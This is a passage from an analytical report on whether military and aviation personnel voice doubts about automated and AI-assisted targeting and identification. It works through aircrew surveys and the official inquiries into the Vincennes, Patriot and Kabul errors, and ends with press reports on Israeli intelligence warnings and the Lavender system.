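First officers and pursers, in the middle of the hierarchy, spoke up about half as often as flight attendants, so silence did not simply increase as rank fell. Most pursers cited a conflict between safety and efficiency, and they cited time pressure far more than any other group. A targeting officer is in a similar position, having to keep targets moving through the process while deciding which of the analysts' doubts to pass on. If pursers passed on flight attendants' concerns only as often as they voiced their own, about 16% of those concerns would reach the cockpit by that route (0.58 × 0.28).

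Fear of punishment explains less of the crews' silence than it seems to. Flight attendants named it far more often than first officers did, yet they spoke up nearly twice as often. The percentages describe why people stayed silent on one occasion they remembered, so they can't predict how often people will stay silent. Half of the flight attendants and a third of the first officers also thought that speaking up would be futile. Promising these people that they wouldn't be punished might not help much, since they expected their colleagues to ignore them.

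In the cockpit, the most common reason for staying silent was fear of damaging a relationship. Two pilots who share a small space for hours may let a doubt pass to stay on good terms, and so may two analysts on a night shift. The figure of 87 for captains is harder to interpret, because Bienefeld and Grote define speaking up as something people do towards those of higher status, and nobody on the aircraft outranks the captain.

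The earlier worked example assumed that operators voice 40% of their doubts, which led the team to stop 16 of 100 errors. If operators spoke up as often as first officers did, the team would stop about 12. At the flight attendants' rate, it would stop about 23. The invented 40% therefore seems reasonable, but it may be too high for people in the middle ranks.

These figures depend on memory, which is unreliable for events as minor as an unspoken doubt. A HuffPost article on the same study cites a report by British accident investigators that surviving crew members often recall a bad "gut feeling" just before a crash. Survivors have good reason to remember such a feeling, while crews who felt the same before an uneventful landing have probably forgotten it. A survey can estimate how many doubts went unspoken, but it can't count the errors that nobody noticed.

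Other pilots have reported similar experiences more recently. Most of the pilots in *The Persistence of Safety Silence* (Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) said that, as first officers, they had hesitated to share safety information or that others had tried to silence them after they shared it. They blamed a psychologically unsafe flight deck. By then, airlines had spent decades training crews in teamwork, so an armed force shouldn't expect one course to solve the problem.

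A targeting chain consists of several teams, so an analyst may need to raise a doubt with people outside their own. *Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems* (2020) examines speaking up within and across teams, using data from 1,490 aircrew members at a European airline. Within a team, people spoke up more if they had higher status or if their leaders seemed to welcome contributions, in both cases at least partly because they felt safer. Pursers spoke up more to the other team if they felt safe within their own, while how safe they felt with the other team had no effect.

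By analogy, an analyst's willingness to call the operations floor may depend less on the colonel there than on colleagues in the analyst's own cell. If so, the head of a small cell might be able to encourage such calls even without being able to change how the headquarters behaves. But the study measured each person's own perception of safety, not a belief shared by the team. A confident person might both feel safer and speak up more, whatever the team is like.

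### Evidence from armed forces

Swain and colleagues argue that the concept of psychological safety applies to armed forces, partly because researchers have already studied it there. They cite work on military integration, on stress in the Spanish Air Force, and on a Swedish staff exercise in which Hedlund and Österberg (2013) examined team learning. These studies show that researchers can apply the concept to military units, but not that psychological safety makes anyone more likely to contradict a superior.

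The Swedish exercise is the most relevant, because a military staff that pools information and advises a commander resembles a targeting cell. Swain and colleagues say that Hedlund and Österberg looked at psychological safety "with an eye toward group learning behavior", but do not report the results. An exercise may also put less pressure on the staff than a war would, because nobody dies if they are too slow.

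Swain and colleagues also argue that civilian teams resemble military ones. Surgical teams also have steep hierarchies, police officers and firefighters also face danger, and researchers have linked psychological safety to benefits in all three groups. This is perhaps the stronger of their two arguments, but the similarity has limits. A nurse who falls out with a surgeon can look for a job at another hospital, while a lieutenant who offends a major may have to serve under the major for another year. Swain and colleagues themselves warn that some personality measures work differently in military samples.

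Swain and colleagues also point out that US Army leadership doctrine mentions psychological safety, in a field manual that instructs leaders to look at unit climate surveys and consider whether members feel psychologically safe and protected. They don't count this as evidence that the concept works. But because units already run these surveys, the Army could use them to collect some evidence with little extra work. More specific questions would be more useful, such as whether members would contradict a superior who had accepted a doubtful recommendation, and what they think would happen to them afterwards.

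The UK Ministry of Defence interviewed the senior responsible owners and project directors of 12 major projects for *Psychological Safety in MOD Major Projects* (2022). The projects are large procurement and change programmes, so the study covers people who build and buy things for the armed forces, not people who choose targets. Modern Civil Service's *How the MOD is creating psychologically safe environments to enable project success* (2023) lists factors that helped or hindered psychological safety, including how leaders communicate a vision and whether teams learn from experience.

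The choice of interviewees is the main problem. Project directors can describe what they do to encourage candour, but they are badly placed to know what their staff don't tell them. In the airline survey, captains reported speaking up almost three times as often as first officers, so a ministry that asked only senior staff would greatly overestimate how often its people speak up.

The Ministry of Defence has also had trouble listening to people who do speak up. According to its *The Ajax Lessons Learned Review*, an earlier review in December 2021 found failings in how the ministry handled health and safety concerns raised during trials of the Ajax armoured vehicle. A survey of whether staff felt able to speak up could have missed these failings. Detecting them would require asking staff what happened after they last raised a concern.

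### The costs of high psychological safety

Psychological safety makes it easier to suggest bad ideas as well as good ones. Swain and colleagues cite Pearsall and Ellis (2011), who found that teams with a strong utilitarian outlook, judging actions by their results, were more likely to behave unethically when psychological safety was high. Similarly, in a targeting cell where everyone believes that a strike will save their own troops, an analyst who feels safe may propose understating the expected civilian deaths, and colleagues who feel equally safe may agree.

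Swain and colleagues also worry that teams with high psychological safety will monitor each other less. The evidence is indirect, because the earlier study of self-managing teams was about trust, which they reason psychological safety can increase. This is plausible, but a targeting cell isn't self-managing, and its commander can require a second check whether or not the analysts trust each other. Analysts who get on well may still treat that check as a formality.

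The most relevant drawback is that on routine tasks, once psychological safety was already high, more of it went along with worse performance, according to Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), whom Swain and colleagues also cite. Checking hundreds of yellow boxes in a shift is very routine work. But much depends on what a commander counts as performance. A cell that asks more questions may look better if the measure is how many wrong targets get through, while it will look worse on targets processed per hour, even if it prevents a strike on a water tanker.

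Deng and colleagues (2019) linked psychological safety to less fear of failure and, in some situations, to less motivation to work. Swain and colleagues fear that this could be disastrous where failure can kill people. A commander could try to avoid this by reducing analysts' fear of a colonel's sarcasm but not their fear of striking the wrong truck. In practice it may be hard to reduce only one of these fears, because analysts who stop worrying about the colonel may also prepare less carefully for the colonel's questions.

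Accountability seems to help with this. Swain and colleagues cite two studies in which performance could suffer under high psychological safety unless people also felt accountable. This is consistent with the earlier flight-simulation experiment, where people who had to answer for their accuracy relied less blindly on an automated aid. Each week, a commander could ask every analyst to explain a sample of the labels they accepted and rejected, without punishing anyone for an honest mistake.

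Swain and colleagues think the risk of all these drawbacks may be low, and that armed forces should aim for more psychological safety anyway. That seems reasonable for units where juniors rarely speak up. The recommendation less clearly suits a cell whose members already argue freely about every label, where more rigorous checking would probably help more than further encouragement to speak up.

### Factors that commanders and organisations can change

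The organisation around a team may matter as much to psychological safety as the leader's behaviour, which is the focus of most advice. In Edmondson's study, psychological safety correlated at 0.70 with "context support" (access to resources, information and rewards) and at 0.63 with the leader's coaching. When she analysed both together, context support was clearly statistically significant and coaching narrowly missed the usual threshold. But her measure of coaching was crude. According to Psych Safety, it consisted of three questions about the leader's availability.

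For a targeting cell, context support could mean access to a second sensor, the software's error rates and enough staff to look at an image twice. These let an analyst raise a doubt and settle it within minutes. Without them, the analyst can only tell a major that something looks odd, which is much more uncomfortable.

Swain and colleagues cite more studies for humility, which includes admitting one's weaknesses and accepting advice, than for any other leader behaviour. Coutifaris and Grant (2021) found that leaders who openly discussed criticism they had received helped to create psychological safety. A major could easily do this at the start of a shift by describing a wrong label he or she accepted last week and saying who pointed it out. But leaders have to keep this up, because Swain and colleagues also cite evidence that inconsistent humility can undo the benefit.

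The evidence for competence is weaker. Swain and colleagues cite two studies, one with a title about the effects of listening and one based on interviews in primary care. It makes sense that people would rather bring a technical doubt to someone who will understand it, which is another reason to train commanders as well as analysts.

A leader's response to bad news probably has a strong effect too, although the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. One of the furniture company's publications teams scored 3.9 for psychological safety, while two other teams with the same design and resources scored 5.0 and 5.9. A member of the lowest-scoring team said its leader did not want to know when things went badly. This fits what the aircrew said about futility.

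The evidence on rank distance is more mixed. Swain and colleagues cite a 2016 study of error reporting by junior doctors, in which greater power distance was associated with lower psychological safety. But they also cite research on high-stakes teams by Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015), whose title says that hierarchical values predict both "success and mortality". Hierarchy may both help a team act together and stop its members from warning each other. If so, an armed force would do better to suspend rank briefly, while staff assess a target, than to weaken it in general.

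In Edmondson's study, how long members had been in their team made no significant difference to psychological safety once she accounted for coaching and context support. This gives little support to the idea that military staff's frequent changes of post harm psychological safety. But her teams had an average tenure of 2.4 years, so she can't rule out a problem in a cell whose members arrived last month.

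The role of promotion is harder to assess. Edmondson lists it among the things people fear losing if they make a bad impression, but she doesn't include it as a variable in her model. The aircrew's "fear of punishment" could cover anything from a scolding to the end of a career. An armed force could use its own records to check whether officers whose superiors noted their objections were later promoted more slowly than similar officers.

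### Teams that use AI

Psychological safety could lead a team to use AI more, to challenge it more, or both. Edmondson's concept of learning behaviour includes trying new methods as well as talking about errors, so an analyst who feels safe may be quicker both to try new software and to say that it is wrong. Researchers who only asked how often people use the software would be measuring adoption, and might count a cell that accepts every label as a success. To measure challenge, they would have to know which outputs were wrong, who noticed and who told a superior.

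Among the aircrew, pilots mostly kept quiet to protect a relationship, but an analyst has no relationship with targeting software to protect. If the same motive matters in a targeting cell, such a study should find that most silences come after a colleague has accepted the software's answer. Researchers could ask operators to recall the last recommendation they doubted without saying so, and whether a superior had already endorsed it. If most of these silences came before any endorsement, fear of contradicting a superior would not be the main reason, and researchers could look instead at workload, a sense of futility or analysts' doubts about their own skill.

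## Official investigations of the USS Vincennes, Patriot and Kabul errors

The airline surveys rely on people's memories of when they kept quiet. After a military error, investigators can question witnesses within days and check their answers against radar recordings, radio tapes and logs of the buttons operators pressed. In the best-documented case, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. An officer had said the aircraft might be civilian, and the captain acknowledged him, then fired two or three minutes later.

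The public findings on the Patriot missile losses of 2003 and the Kabul drone strike of 2021 contain much less about who said what than those on the Vincennes. None of these cases involved software like Maven. Patriot and the Vincennes's combat system, Aegis, followed rules that people had programmed, and no AI recommendation is known to have played a part in Kabul. The cases can still show how a wrong identification spreads through a military team and what happens to anyone's doubts about it.

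### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The Vincennes, a US cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot it down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry reconstructs those minutes almost second by second. The Department of Defense published it with his superiors' comments as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

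The crew had several reasons to fear an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and intelligence staff had warned of an assault around the 4 July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The airliner flew towards the ship and didn't answer radio warnings. The crew also knew that an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

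| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded about the airliner | What people on the Vincennes did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reported a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain's air-warfare adviser reported an F-14 to the task force; another officer suggested a commercial aircraft |
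| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The captain decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The captain turned the firing key |

The F-14 label came from a misread signal. Ships and aircraft use identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query and reads the code that an aircraft's transponder sends back. Throughout its flight, the airliner sent only one code, of a type that both civilian and military aircraft use. But the identification supervisor also saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen without moving the area that his equipment was querying. The equipment kept querying the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft parked there probably replied.

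As the airliner came within about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, whose job included passing air-tracking data to the officers, began reporting that it was descending. It was climbing, and his own console showed this. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they already expect. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out only the falling range, which others took for altitude, or may have swapped the two numbers himself.

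### Whether Aegis "correctly identified" the airliner

Aegis accurately tracked the airliner, including its climb, but could not identify it. A common version of the story, that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew ignored the identification, is wrong. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his comments on the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. Its radar operators couldn't even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

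A crew member also mislabelled the aircraft as an F-14 on one of the large screens that the captain and his advisers used. Anyone who looked at that screen afterwards saw a label much like Maven's yellow box, except that a person had put it there. The screen showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. The airliner was inside it, about three miles from the centre. The captain, Will Rogers, still took that distance as a sign that the aircraft was not a commercial flight, because he believed that commercial pilots kept to the centre line.

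The large screens couldn't show changes in altitude as they happened. To check the coordinator's reports, an officer had to look at a small readout on a console. The air-warfare adviser had one directly in front of him but didn't use it. He later told investigators, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

Rogers's mistake was close to the opposite of automation bias, because he trusted his colleagues' word over the system's correct data. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on that data. But he might still have fired, because the data showed a climbing aircraft that was approaching the ship and not answering, and the crew thought an attacker could do all of that too.

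### What happened to the doubt

At 06:51, an officer in the ship's combat information centre saw the aircraft slowly climbing through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) to Rogers and the air-warfare adviser. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the report. Crowe wrote that no one else there disputed the F-14 label, and Fogarty's timeline records no follow-up from the officer or question from Rogers.

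An officer had noticed that the label might be wrong and told Captain Rogers, who could act on it. It is less certain that Rogers ignored him. Rogers had told the task force he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he held off when it reached that distance. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, attributed the delay to the absence of radar emissions from the aircraft. The officer's remark may also have contributed, but nothing in the timeline shows that it did.

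Under the task force's instructions, crews labelled all aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until something showed otherwise. The remark "possible COMAIR" could not overcome that label because the rule required proof. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 report, the crew would probably have treated the airliner the same way, because it would still have been a possible enemy. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction, which may have been as useful to future doubters as any encouragement to speak up.

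The officer may also have left out his best evidence. The timeline records his conclusion, but not whether he told Rogers that the aircraft was climbing. If he had, the later reports of a descent would have contradicted what the captain already knew, and someone might have checked the altitude readout. This is speculation, but it fits the earlier point that a specific claim about a truck is easier to check than a hunch.

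This crew does not seem to have kept quiet out of fear of rank. The tactical information coordinator used every pause on the internal network to report on the aircraft, and eventually began yelling. Fogarty believed that the coordinator saw the officer formally coordinating air defence as inexperienced and weak, and took the lead himself. Crist complained that the air-warfare adviser, an experienced officer, had relied on "one or two second class petty officers" without checking.

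A survey might well have found that people on the Vincennes felt able to speak up, but the coordinator repeated a false report many times, while the other officer, as far as the timeline shows, raised a valid doubt once. Greater psychological safety alone would not have helped Rogers tell which of them was right. Crowe proposed that senior air-defence staff confirm important reports themselves, especially ones that change the tactical picture just before the captain fires. Under that rule, someone would have checked the altitude readout. None of the recommendations that the Navy left unredacted covers how a captain should respond to a dissenting report.

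### Doubts on another ship

The USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two members of its crew judged from the transponder code that the aircraft was a Haj flight, carrying pilgrims. They recalled telling the officer who directed the ship's weapons, but he did not recall hearing them. A witness on the Sides described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. The ship's captain decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of its course and the absence of radar emissions, and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

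By then the Sides was under Rogers's tactical control, but the timeline records no message telling him that its captain had reached a different conclusion. His view was perhaps the most useful one available, because the crew of the Sides were not in the gunfight and had not started from the Vincennes's reading of the military code. However, the captain was partly judging the danger to his own ship, which the airliner was not heading towards, and he may have assumed that the crew of the better-equipped cruiser knew more.

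In the survey of aircrew, people who felt safe within their own team spoke up more readily to another team. The case of the Sides suggests a more basic requirement, that somebody has to think of passing the opinion on. A targeting cell that disagrees with a neighbouring headquarters about a truck could easily reach its own view and consider the matter closed. Requiring units that track the same target to report conflicting identifications would take little effort, although in the case of the Sides there would have been only about a minute to report the conflict.

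### The Patriot losses of 2003

In the Patriot cases, the system itself misidentified the aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a US Army Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery fired in self-defence and killed the Tornado's two crew members.

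*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), the public summary of the British board of inquiry, lists several failures that had to coincide. The software's criteria were broad enough to match an aircraft descending to land because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the crew did not know about. The battery could have queried the aircraft with another type of code, but nobody had loaded those codes.

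The operators saw a missile symbol coming straight towards them, got no reply to their IFF query, and had about a minute to decide. They had few other sources of information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The board thought a wider view of the air operation would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

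Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised recognising generic threats more than spotting false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had followed the rules of engagement for a missile, so an operator who wanted to wait would have had to argue against the software, the training and the rules while believing a missile was about to hit the battery.

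On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, says that Patriot classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so White's aircraft must have been classified as a ballistic missile. Fox News reports a further incident in which a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, whose pilot then bombed a radar.

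Neither public document mentions a crew member who objected. Both are short, and the board's full report is classified, so this is weak evidence that nobody did. The documents are much more informative about why people might not have noticed an error. The operators of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had only evidence that agreed with the software.

There were so many friendly aircraft that false alarms were likely even if the software was very accurate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had, for example, mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about eight false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so almost half the alarms would have been false. An operator told that the software was right 99.98% of the time would probably not have guessed this.

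John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for several decades, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army drilled crews in set routines and did too little to teach them when the automation might be wrong. In his view, a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one, regardless of the doctrine on human control. This is an insider's interpretation, but the British board and the Defense Science Board both reached similar conclusions about training.

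One doubt about Patriot existed well before the war, although not in the battery. The encrypted IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board wrote that the failure was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The board knew of the problem from exercises, so staff had apparently noticed and reported it. But the department had not acted firmly enough, and an operator with a minute to decide could not make up for that.

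### Comparing the remedies

The Defense Science Board wanted more "operator involvement and control", supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted better IFF equipment and closer links between air-defence systems. The published British recommendations were mostly about aircraft and coordination. They included research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer cooperation between airspace planners and users. The head of the RAF's Strike Command added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

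The difference partly reflects what each country controlled. The Ministry of Defence could modify Tornados, but it could only seek changes to Patriot by sending its findings to the Americans and asking liaison officers to follow up. The British board criticised Patriot's criteria, rules and training as contributory factors, so it did not blame the aircraft alone.

More operator control would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, because the operators already made the decision to fire. A second confirmation button would only have made them confirm the missile symbol twice. They needed a reason to doubt it, such as a picture of friendly air traffic or training in false alarms. The British remedies could have prevented the misidentification, because a working IFF reply would have stopped the software from classifying the Tornado as a missile.

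The Defense Science Board recognised that giving operators more control also has a drawback. Patriot's designers made it largely automatic so that it could cope with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, its crews successfully engaged at least eight, and probably all nine, of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. If every crew had waited for each track to change course, some real missiles might have got through. How much a crew should trust the system therefore depends on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles are in the sky, which a commander can estimate before a shift and tell the crew.

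### What hindsight and institutions distort

Recordings can establish a sequence of events in detail. Aegis recorded that one operator on the Vincennes pressed the same button more than 20 times in about two minutes because the officer who had to authorise his request had not completed the necessary steps. The recordings also exposed false memories. An air-control supervisor remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet, but Fogarty found that it was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as it fell into the sea.

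That false memory seems to have spread to official accounts. The ship's report said the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted him on both points. The first official account of an incident may therefore repeat the error that caused it.

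Recordings capture doubts less reliably than actions. Two sailors on the Sides said they had mentioned a Haj flight, but the officer they named did not recall it. No log could establish whether they spoke too quietly, spoke to someone else, or misremembered speaking at all. Investigators can count button presses, but to learn what people thought and did not say, they have to ask people who already know that everyone on the airliner died.

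Recordings also cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Crist and Crowe had the same investigation report, but Crist thought the last false report of a descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it unlikely to have decided the matter. Any claim about whether one more objection would have saved Flight 655 is a guess.

Hindsight makes the correct warnings stand out. Readers who know that the aircraft was an Airbus will notice "possible COMAIR" at once, but Rogers heard it during a gunfight, among conflicting reports. Investigations also start from failures, so they don't show how often officers gave the same warning about aircraft that turned out to be hostile. Without knowing that, one can't tell how much weight a captain should give it. Captains had also learned from the attack on the Stark that waiting too long could get their own sailors killed.

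The institutions behind the investigation also had an interest in its outcome. Crist, who headed Central Command, appointed Fogarty, a senior officer on his own staff, to investigate a shootdown by the command's own forces. Crowe, who endorsed the findings, had given the inaccurate public account. According to Time, Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the incident would damage the reputation of the controversial Aegis system, and leaked findings then put the blame on the crew. Fogarty nevertheless published data that contradicted the Navy's earlier story, which is a good reason to believe him on the altitude, but his opinions about whether anyone was negligent deserve more caution.

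The result only partly fits Elish's moral crumple zone. The leaks protected the technology's reputation at the operators' expense, as she would predict, but the Navy punished none of the operators. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that no officer or sailor would face discipline. In a memo reproduced in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the defence secretary said that an administrative censure should be withdrawn. Leniency may have made it easier for witnesses to be candid. It also meant that the adviser who failed to look at his console faced no more formal consequences than the officer who suggested the aircraft might be an airliner.

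### Kabul and the proposal for a red team

The Kabul strike involved much less time pressure. On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike cell, the team that directed the drone, had followed the car for about eight hours. They believed that its driver, an aid worker, was preparing a bomb attack like the one that had killed 13 US service members at Kabul airport three days earlier.

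Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The staff expected a white Toyota with a bomb, and they read ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. Video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but the general said this was easy to miss in real time.

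No software is known to have recommended the target, so the case is a reminder that people can make this kind of mistake without AI. An intelligence report shaped what the staff looked for, as a machine-generated label might have. If such a label had agreed with the report, the staff would probably have found the report even harder to question. If it had disagreed, somebody might have looked again. The case therefore does not show whether adding AI to a strike cell would make such mistakes more or less common.

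Said proposed putting a red team in the strike cell to challenge the identification. This addresses the personal risk of speaking up. An analyst who disputes a colonel's target may look disloyal, but red-team members are expected to raise objections and would be failing at their job if they never did. Training trials would have to establish whether red teams improve decisions. The proposal suits Kabul, where the staff had hours, much better than a Patriot battery with one minute.

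### The civilian-harm plan and its decline

In August 2022, the Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan with 133 actions under 11 objectives. Under the plan, red teams were to help avoid mistaken target identification, sometimes as a deliberate step in the targeting process (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2026). Said's office, the Air Force's inspector general, published at least one of the nine earlier studies that informed the plan, so Said's review probably influenced it.

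The department put some of the plan into practice. The Army revived a school for red teams, which held its first course from August to October 2023. Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training on cognitive bias and required it before deployments. The inspector general judged that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four.

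Progress then stalled and in places reversed. That month, the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army proposed major changes to the programme, including eliminating or drastically reducing its centre of expertise on civilian protection. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but staff left or moved to other work, the Army stopped funding a database of civilian harm, and the steering committee did not meet after December 2024. Army officials said they had halted all their work under the plan, including funding for red-team instructors.

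An official at one combatant command said they did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change significantly. Officers considering a red-team post could have reasoned the same way. Even without a formal order to stop, they could see that the institution had become less interested in being challenged. A similar sense of futility kept some of the surveyed aircrew quiet, but here it affected whole commands.

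Slow hiring and poor oversight also contributed. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the programme was already struggling with both before the proposals. The steering committee didn't settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began, and its system for tracking progress contained inaccurate data. At the end of the 2025 fiscal year, none of the 11 objectives was fully complete.

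One of the plan's disputed actions required the Joint Staff to standardise the words that intelligence and operations personnel use for levels of certainty. Without common terms, an analyst could write "probable launcher" to mean slightly better than even odds, and a commander could read it as nearly certain. The inspector general concluded that the work on this action might not meet the plan's intent. The Joint Staff asked the inspector general to delete that conclusion and several others, maintaining that the department was still meeting its legal duties. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had provided no new evidence.

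The review counted courses, posts, policies and meetings, so it can't show whether a red team ever stopped a strike or whether losing its instructors led to one. Joint Staff and command officials warned that the cuts would raise the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. They know the work well, but some also had programmes to defend.

A former chief of harm assessments at the civilian protection centre called the review a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security questioned the independence of the inspector general's office, because the Pentagon's previous inspector general was suddenly dismissed and his successor had ties to the Trump administration. It also noted that many of the findings matched earlier research by CIVIC, which works to protect civilians in conflict. An office under political pressure would have had more reason to understate the cuts than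 to exaggerate them, so the evidence of lost staff and money is probably sound.

The inspector general recommended that the Pentagon write a plan to comply with the law on civilian casualties, and that the Joint Staff help give commands training on cognitive bias and sample procedures for strike cells. The under secretary for policy did not accept that a compliance plan was necessary, and the Joint Staff's response did not address the specifics, so both recommendations were unresolved in May 2026. The Intercept (2026) reported in August that ten Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth in July, saying the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply with the law. It also reported that Hegseth had fired the military's top lawyers, who advise leaders on the law of armed conflict.

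## Reports from Israeli intelligence, Gaza and the Iran war

Much less is publicly known about more recent cases than about the Vincennes. Most of the information comes from journalists' anonymous sources, and the armed forces concerned have denied the central claims, declined to discuss them or not yet published their findings. AI software played some part in the targeting of people in Gaza, in a US strike on an Iranian school and in the near-interception of a Chinese ship. In Israeli intelligence, juniors gave warnings months before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and their superiors rejected them, though no AI recommendation is known to have caused that failure.

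### Warnings before 7 October 2023

More than a year before Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence obtained the group's plan for a mass assault across the Gaza border. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, warned that Hamas had held a day-long exercise that closely resembled the plan. According to a New York Times report that November, a colonel in the army's Gaza division praised the analysis but called the scenario imaginary. The analyst replied that Hamas was preparing for a war, not just a raid on a village. Young conscripts who watched the border through cameras also reported suspicious training, and survivors among them later said that commanders had dismissed their warnings.

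In February 2025, the Israeli army published summaries of its own inquiries. They concluded that intelligence officers had wrongly believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a large war, and had treated Hamas's attack plan as unrealistic. A panel led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, later judged several of the inquiries inadequate, so they show what the army admits but may not cover everything that went wrong.

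The Unit 8200 analyst noticed the danger, told someone senior and persisted after the colonel politely rebuffed the warning. More psychological safety would hardly have made the analyst speak more plainly. The warning failed because the colonel already had a theory of what Hamas wanted, and someone who is sure that no attack is coming can dismiss any exercise as training.

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's-advocate unit, often called *ipcha mistabra* (Aramaic for "the opposite is likely"), to argue against the prevailing assessment. The army's leaders still held on to a false belief for years, though it is harder to establish how firmly the unit challenged that belief. A permanent unit can also lose influence because senior officers who receive a contrary paper every few weeks can come to regard it as routine.

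Some people also blame technology. In the years before the attack, Unit 8200 reorganised itself around data science and AI under Yossi Sariel, who had written a book about combining people and machines. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that former commanders claimed the reorganisation had weakened a culture in which low-ranking analysts could take warnings to the top. The claim is disputed. The July 2023 warning counts somewhat against it, because that warning came from inside the reorganised unit and reached a colonel outside the unit.

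However, one warning is too little evidence to judge how the reorganisation affected dissent. The change may have discouraged other analysts whose doubts nobody wrote down, or made senior officers so confident in their sensors that they saw less need to listen. The army could test the first possibility by counting the dissenting papers that Unit 8200's analysts wrote before and after the reorganisation, and recording the rank of the most senior person who answered each one.

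### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender estimated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was male. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's claim that reviewers often acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

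If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking for a male voice or name would have removed the women among them and left every wrongly marked man on the list.

The officer also said he handled dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes, so lack of time can't fully explain such brief reviews unless he spent most of his shift on other work. He may have thought a longer look would achieve nothing, or that his superiors did not want one. The Patriot crews, by contrast, had only about a minute.

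The Israeli army denied that it used an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a database that combines sources can easily produce a ranked list of names, and analysts can treat that list as a decision whatever its official purpose. The main disagreement is over whether analysts did examine each target independently. Neither a written requirement nor six people's recollections of their own part of a large army can settle this.

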